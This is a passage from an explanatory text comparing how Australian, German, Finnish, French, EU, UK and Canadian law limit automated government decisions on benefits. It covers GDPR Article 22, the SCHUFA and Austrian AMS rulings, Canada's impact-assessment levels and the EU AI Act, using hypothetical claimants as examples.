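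Parliament does not appear to have changed this. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) lists only one July amendment on automation, the duty to publish. The department's August summary, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), lists none. Plan Partners' *NDIS Bill 2026 passes into law*, a summary by a company that manages participants' funding, lists human review of automated decisions as an addition. But the bill already included review rights, so this may only be a loose description of them.

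The automation provisions took effect on 27 August 2026. On its page *Securing the NDIS for future generations* (2026), the agency promises to leave complex decisions, and any that call for discretion or judgement, to people, and it gives decisions about plans as an example. This promise goes further than the act. The agency could keep it for years, but the minister can extend the list of automated sections without a new act of Parliament.

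Critics wanted firmer limits on automation. People with Disability Australia's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) called on Parliament to prohibit automated decision-making. A ban without exceptions would have made it hard to process 660,000 claims a day. Brennan and colleagues proposed that software should generally not exercise discretion unless the result is clearly and unambiguously to the person's benefit, which comes close to asymmetric delegation. They also noted that every example of automation in the government's original memorandum was a rejection.

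#### A law for every agency

The NDIS law is one of many Australian laws that allow a computer to make decisions. By 2024, Australian acts contained 46 such provisions, with no common set of safeguards. In 2023, the Royal Commission into Robodebt had called for a consistent legal framework. In 2026, the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing one, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

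Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, did not wait for it and proposed a private member's bill on 7 September 2026. The bill, which she describes in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), would require agencies to disclose where they use automated decisions. It would also require human oversight and a power to override in high-risk decisions, and give people a right to a fast review. If Leo's refusal counted as high-risk, his caseworker might then be able to correct it herself. Bills of this kind rarely pass without government support.

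The duty to disclose would help people challenge automated decisions, because they cannot easily argue that a program fettered a discretion if they don't know that a program decided. iTnews reports that Australia's information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, and none had published a policy on it.

### Germany, Finland and France

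German law takes nearly the opposite approach to discretion from Australian law. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. A person must therefore decide every case under a discretionary power, even if nine out of ten are easy, whereas an Australian agency can list the easy cases and automate those.

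The rule applies only to fully automated decisions, so it does not cover decisions in which an official signs a model's recommendation. Social benefits fall under a separate provision, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, which allows full automation unless something about the case calls for an official. The authority must also consider significant facts that a claimant supplies and that the automated procedure would miss. If Nadia, the cleaner who resigned when her bus was cancelled, explained this when applying for benefits in Germany, the office would have to consider her explanation even if the automated procedure would miss it.

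Finland amended its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023 to allow automated decisions that need no case-by-case consideration. Once an official has assessed any part of a case that does need such consideration, the authority may automate the rest. Trelleborg divides the work in roughly this way, with a caseworker drawing up the activity plan and software then processing the application. Under the Finnish act, the software must follow rules that people wrote in advance, which excludes a model that learned its criteria from old case files.

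Finnish law also treats grants and refusals differently. An authority may automate a decision about a person only if that person can ask for a free administrative review, but it does not have to offer one if it has accepted the claim in full and nobody else is affected. The law therefore gives people who are refused a way back to an official, but it still allows software to refuse them, so it does not go as far as asymmetric delegation.

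In France, the limit comes from the constitution. In June 2018 the Constitutional Council approved a law that let public authorities base individual decisions on an algorithm alone, but attached conditions. The authority must control the algorithm and its development well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm processed her case. The Council concluded that an authority may not rely solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the authority's control and approval.

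The Council was concerned about algorithms that revise their own rules, so it did not ban all machine learning. A model that developers train once and then freeze applies the same rules to every claimant. But the authority must still be able to explain the result. A linear model like RISK in Denmark, which adds up weighted facts, could probably meet this requirement. A large language model would have more difficulty, even if frozen, because it can produce a fluent explanation that does not describe how it reached the result.

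### When a decision counts as automated

European data protection law regulates automated decisions according to human involvement, whether or not they are discretionary. The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, divides the article's test into three parts. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

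Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, so Nadia's case easily meets the last condition. Whether a decision is "solely" automated is harder to settle. If any human contribution were enough, an office could avoid the rule by having an employee approve every decision without reviewing it. The EU's data protection authorities therefore said in their 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful rather than token. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition, and under that reading an agency has to comply even if nobody complains.

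Under the three exceptions to Article 22, an organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. Public bodies will usually need the third, because people who depend on a benefit are hardly free to withhold consent. Article 22 therefore restricts automation by the state less than its wording suggests, since a parliament can pass a law that permits it, though that law must still protect people's rights and interests. Stricter conditions apply to health data and other sensitive information, which matters for care and disability benefits.

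#### Scores that other people rely on

On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case began when a lender refused a woman a loan and she asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and did not decide anything. The court rejected this argument. In this case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

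The judgment brings the law closer to effective authority because the court considered how the score affects the outcome, not only who signs. But the court did not say how strong the influence must be. If a bad score raises the share of refusals from 10% to 95%, the lender clearly draws strongly on it. If the share rises only from 40% to 55%, as in the example of the child protection score, the score still changes the outcome for many people, but a judge could reasonably decide either way.

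Austria's courts had to apply this to the public employment service, AMS, which had developed a model that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work from facts such as age, sex, education and previous employment. AMS would use the estimates to sort people into groups with good, middling and poor prospects, and a person's group would affect the support they received. Advisers could change the group. The data protection authority prohibited the system in 2020, but a court lifted the ban later that year, partly because advisers had the final say.

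Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned the lower court's ruling and sent the case back. The lower court had to establish how far the advisers' decisions really depended on the model's result. It could not settle this by pointing to an instruction that advisers have the last word.

Counting how often advisers agreed with the model would not be enough either, as the university admissions experiment showed. A court would learn more from a comparison of how advisers assess similar jobseekers with and without the model's result. Agencies seldom have such evidence and a jobseeker cannot produce it, so it matters a great deal which side has the burden of proof.

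Article 22 also applies to companies. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's deactivation of some drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. Rijo also links an €825 million fine on Uber in 2026 to automated decisions under Article 22. A public body that relies on an official's quick signature on automated decisions therefore takes a real legal risk, although it could ask for a law authorising the automation more easily than Uber could.

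#### Explanations and proposed changes

The GDPR also requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice explained in February 2025 that this means the procedure and principles the organisation actually applied. An organisation that considers these a trade secret must submit them to the competent authority or a court instead of simply refusing to answer. Nadia could receive this information and still not learn that a cancelled bus could excuse her resignation.

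Article 22 has been read as a prohibition, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also let a company automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Public bodies would gain little from this, because they would generally still need a law authorizing the automated decision.

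Since 5 February 2026, the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, except where the decisions use sensitive data such as health information. The safeguards include telling people about the decision and letting them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A British benefits office therefore no longer needs one of the three exceptions to automate an ordinary refusal. But the claimant has to act first, which is also the weakness of appeals generally.

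British law still depends on what counts as meaningful human involvement, because decisions that have enough of it fall outside these provisions. Under both British and European rules, an agency has an incentive to describe a quick check as a review. Neither set of rules specifies a minimum time per file or an error rate that reviewers must be able to detect.

### Duties that grow with the impact

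Canada's federal government sets rules for automated systems according to how much damage they could do. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials to make them. Before putting such a system into use, a department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score places the system on one of four levels. The table shows the rules as they stood in 2025.

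| Level | Share of the maximum score | Expected impact | Who may make the final decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | Only a person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent and irreversible | Only a person |

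The questionnaire first adds up points for risks, such as affecting people's income or using personal data. It then adds up separate points for precautions, such as consulting the people affected, testing the data for bias and keeping records of decisions. A department that earns at least 80% of the available precaution points may deduct 15% from its risk score.

Suppose a department wants to automate decisions on a disability benefit, and its risk points come to 56% of the maximum. With 70% of the precaution points, the score stays at 56%, the system is at Level III, and a person has to make each final decision. If the department improves its paperwork and testing until it has 85% of those points, the score becomes

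56% × 0.85 = 47.6%.

The system is now at Level II, and the software may decide alone. The same can happen to any system with a risk score between 51% and about 58%.

It is reasonable to reward good precautions because they make mistakes less likely, but they don't make a mistake less serious for the person who loses her benefit, and the levels are supposed to measure how serious and reversible the effects are. The department also answers the questions itself. Publishing the answers helps because it lets outsiders see that a system scored 56% before the deduction and ask whether it should have needed a caseworker.

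Canada's directive requires a human to make the decision when a system is at Level III or IV, but it cannot guarantee that the person will decide carefully. Below Level III, departments must still give people notice, reasons and a way to challenge the decision, though these duties are lighter at the lowest level.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 also varies its duties, but according to a system's purpose rather than a score. Its high-risk uses include deciding whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, and reducing or reclaiming those benefits. The list does not name child protection, so whether a hotline score counts as high-risk would depend on how authorities and courts interpret "services".

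Developers of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The public body that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements cover most of what meaningful human review needs, though the act does not expressly mention time. They would be hard to reconcile with a binding output like the one in Australian aged care, if such a system fell under the act.

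The EU AI Act does not generally require a person to make the decision. An agency could let a high-risk system decide benefit claims while trained staff monitor the results and intervene when something looks wrong. The agency would still have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR and its own country's administrative law.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including public benefits. Until then, a claimant has to rely mainly on data protection law and national rules.

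### Influential advice and harmful rules

The laws were written to address different dangers, and each handles some systems badly. The table compares how they treat both advice that changes many outcomes and a simple formula that produces wrong results, such as Robodebt's income averaging.

| Legal limit | Influential advice | A harmful formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australian rules on authority and discretion | No express authority needed if an official decides, but unlawful if she stops using her discretion | Unlawful if it departs from the statute, but Parliament can change the statute |
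| Germany's section 35a | Not covered if an official decides | Allowed if a law permits automation and there is no discretion or margin of judgement |
| Article 22 of the GDPR | Covered if the decision draws strongly on it | Covered if no person is meaningfully involved, but a law can permit it |
| Canada's directive | Covered | Covered, though the system may decide alone at Levels I and II |
| EU AI Act | Covered for listed uses, with exceptions for some minor tasks | Not covered if people wrote all the rules |

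The gap in the last row is serious. The AI Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the Act's duties would apply to a model that learned from data but not to a less accurate formula for averaging income, however many people the formula harmed. Written rules are easier for people to read than learned ones, which partly justifies the difference, but officials knew how Robodebt's formula worked and it still stayed in use for years. Canada's directive avoids this gap by covering both kinds of system.

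Rules that focus on discretion have a different weakness. They protect people well where the law lets an official consider their circumstances, but a legislature can remove that protection by removing the discretion. If Parliament replaced "good reason" with a list of three accepted reasons that left out cancelled buses, a program could lawfully refuse Nadia in almost any of these countries, and an official would have to refuse her too. A rule about automation would not help her, though a constitutional or human rights challenge might, as it did in the South African case.

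Summaries are the hardest case for all of these laws. Suppose a language model leaves the mother's stopped benefit payment out of a summary of Daniel's file. The caseworker thinks about the summary for an hour and makes her own decision. Australian law would not require express authority for the summary. Under Article 22, the caseworker's involvement looks meaningful, and it is unclear whether a text without a score or recommendation could count as something she "draws strongly" on. The AI Act makes an exception for preparatory tasks unless the system profiles people. The mother's best argument might be the ordinary rule that an official must consider relevant facts, but she would first have to find out what the summary left out.
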